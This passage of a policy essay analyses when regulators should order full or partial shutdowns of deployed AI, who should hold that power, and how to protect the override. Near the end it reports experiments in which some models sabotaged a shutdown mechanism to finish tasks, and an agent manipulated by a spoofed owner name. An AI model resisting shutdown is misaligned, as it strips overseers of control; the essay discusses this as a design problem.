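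A smart gun's lock can't distinguish a burglary from target practice, so its designer has to choose one cut-off for recognizing the user in both. Someone who lives alone and fears burglars will want a different cut-off from a parent who fears an accident, which is a reason to let buyers choose among locks.

### A hosted model in hospitals

Suppose that 500 hospitals use a hosted model to summarise notes and adjust drug doses, and a regulator suspects that it is making dangerous errors. Shutting it down for a week would cost $200 million in delayed care if the model is safe, and would prevent $800 million of harm if it is dangerous. A shutdown is therefore justified only if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 200 / (800 + 200), or 20%. If the regulator estimates that chance at 10%, a shutdown would on average prevent $80 million of harm but waste $180 million, so the model should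 stay on.

The regulator could instead order the provider to stop the model from adjusting doses but let it keep summarising notes. This would cost only $20 million if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, it would prevent $600 million of harm but not the other $200 million, which comes from faulty summaries. The threshold falls to 20 / (600 + 20), or about 3%. The table shows the average gain or loss from each choice, compared with leaving the model alone.

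| Chance that the model is dangerous | Full shutdown | Partial stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Lose $180 million | Lose $8 million | Leave it on |
| 10% | Lose $100 million | Gain $42 million | Partial stop |
| 30% | Gain $100 million | Gain $166 million | Partial stop |
| 60% | Gain $400 million | Gain $352 million | Full shutdown |

At a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, a full shutdown is better than doing nothing, but a partial stop is better still. Going from a partial stop to a full one costs an extra $180 million if the model is safe and prevents an extra $200 million of harm if it is dangerous. By the same rule, a full shutdown is justified only when the chance of danger is above 180 / (200 + 180), or about 47%. Once a provider can make a partial stop, the regulator needs less evidence to act but more evidence to justify a full shutdown.

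A backup also makes a mistaken stop cheaper. If the hospitals could switch to another model, and this cut the cost of a needless full shutdown to $50 million, the threshold for a full shutdown would fall from 20% to about 6%. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running while their AI is off. A hospital, for example, would still have to be able to triage patients.

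### Who would get the decision wrong?

People who bear different shares of the cost will reach different decisions from the same evidence. Suppose the hospital model's developer would lose $50 million in revenue from a shutdown and expects to pay only $50 million in damages if the model turns out to be dangerous. The developer's threshold is then 50%. An official whom voters would blame for a disaster, but hardly for a needless shutdown, might act as if the shutdown cost only $20 million, which gives a threshold of about 2%. The true threshold is 20%, so the developer would tend to wait too long and the official to act too soon.

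The authority to stop a system should therefore depend on how many people the stop affects. Users and deploying firms are the most affected when they stop their own use, so they shouldn't need permission. Developers can act fastest and should make partial stops on fairly weak evidence. If a developer refuses to act, a regulator should be able to order a wider stop, but only for a short time, and a court should be able to overturn the order. Infrastructure providers know least about what a system is doing, so they should normally wait for an order unless an agent is attacking their own machines.

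The rule's weakness is that whoever estimates *H* can almost decide the result. ControlAI cites leaders of AI companies who put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 25%. If an official claims that shutting down the hospital model could prevent $8 trillion of harm, the threshold drops to one chance in 40,000, and almost any suspicion would justify a shutdown. People who take extinction seriously may accept that. But nobody can measure such a small chance from a few odd log entries, so the law should require evidence about the particular system as well as a possible catastrophe.

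### What was missing in 1,213 incidents?

Perez's finding that authority is missing more often than technology depends on how he chose and classified the incidents. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and set aside 80 to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then classified the other 1,400, and neither had access to the other's answers. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

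The models recorded whether each system could have been stopped and what, if anything, had stopped it. Perez settled some of their disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had set in advance. Where no specific rule applied, he generally chose the answer that was worse for his argument.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 |
| Someone could have stopped it but did not | 340 |
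| A stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80% of the total. In the other 241, the most common stop was a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product (76 cases). Government agencies stopped the system in 58 cases, courts in 41 and infrastructure providers in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

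The 80% figure overstates how hard AI is to stop. Perez did not count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete, and some harms, such as a fatal car crash, are over in seconds. People are also less likely to report a harm that someone quietly prevented. The 340 cases in the second row are more useful for lawmakers. In those cases, people did not use the means they already had to stop the system, so a new switch or legal power might not have helped.

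The 506-to-126 split depends heavily on Perez's rule for AI-generated content. Perez counted harms such as deepfakes as cases of missing authority, but also recorded that reliable screening was not technically feasible.

Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases and Codex in 322, and both cited it in 249. In 78 cases, a version of the rule had settled a disagreement between the models. Perez found that counting those as missing technology would reduce authority's share from 80% to 68%. Counting all 249 that way would reverse the finding, leaving 257 cases of missing authority and 375 of missing technology. This is an extreme test, because many of the 249 might belong under authority even without the rule, but it shows that the finding is sensitive to the rule.

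The models' judgments were also not very reliable. They agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases where they had agreed and changed the answer in five.

The split was reversed for AI agents, with authority missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. The rule on AI-generated content can't explain this, because it moves cases towards missing authority. But most of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, which often lacked a way to recognise danger in time. In one case, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall. A law requiring an off switch would not have helped, because nobody would have had time to use it.

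### Making mistaken stops rarer and cheaper

Lieu's bill does not specify how strong the evidence of an incident must be before the government orders a shutdown. A law could allow a partial stop on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence for a full shutdown, as in the hospital example.

The U.S. government's response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster shows what can happen when an order is too broad. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the suspension, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced its order with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this was not contempt of court. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI shutdown law should prevent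 officials from replacing an order that a court has blocked with a nearly identical one.

Perez would require each order to give reasons and identify the activity to be stopped, so the company can challenge the order and other users can keep working. Under the current EU rule, a deployer reports a serious incident to the provider before it tells the authorities. He would have the deployer tell both at the same time.

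The public also needs some explanation of a shutdown. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, argue that when AI contributes to an important decision, the institution responsible must specify who can override it, and the person affected must have a way to challenge the result. They are writing about individual decisions, but a patient whose treatment is delayed by a shutdown also has a fair claim to know who ordered it and why.

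If a reviewer reverses the hospital shutdown after one day instead of seven, the mistake costs about $29 million instead of $200 million. The threshold for ordering the shutdown also falls from 20% to about 3%, as long as the reviewer keeps a dangerous model off. Regulators should want quick review as much as companies do, because it lets them act on weaker evidence.

A company also needs to know how it can restart its system. Perez proposes that an order should expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. The order should also specify the conditions for restarting and who can certify that the company has met them. Lieu's bill has no such provisions. American regulators let the 737 MAX fly again once each aircraft had received specified corrections, and did not require the accident investigation to be finished first.

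The override also needs protection. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. In 2017, investigators found malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. A system therefore has to verify who sent a stop command and that the sender has the authority to give it.

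Experiments also show why the control has to be out of the AI system's reach. Schlatter and colleagues, whom Perez cites, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown.

Requiring two officials to approve each shutdown order would make misuse harder. If each would approve an improper order 5% of the time, and they decide independently, both would approve one in 400 improper orders. But if each is unreachable in 10% of emergencies, again independently, a genuine order would stall 19% of the time, so each official would need a deputy.

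The risk of misuse also affects whether a switch is worth having. Suppose a switch prevents $800 million of harm once every 50 years, an average of $16 million a year. If a hacker or a dishonest official misuses it once every 10 years, causing $200 million of harm each time, the average harm is $20 million a year and the switch does more harm than good. If better protection reduces misuse to once every 40 years, that harm falls to $5 million a year and the switch is worth having.
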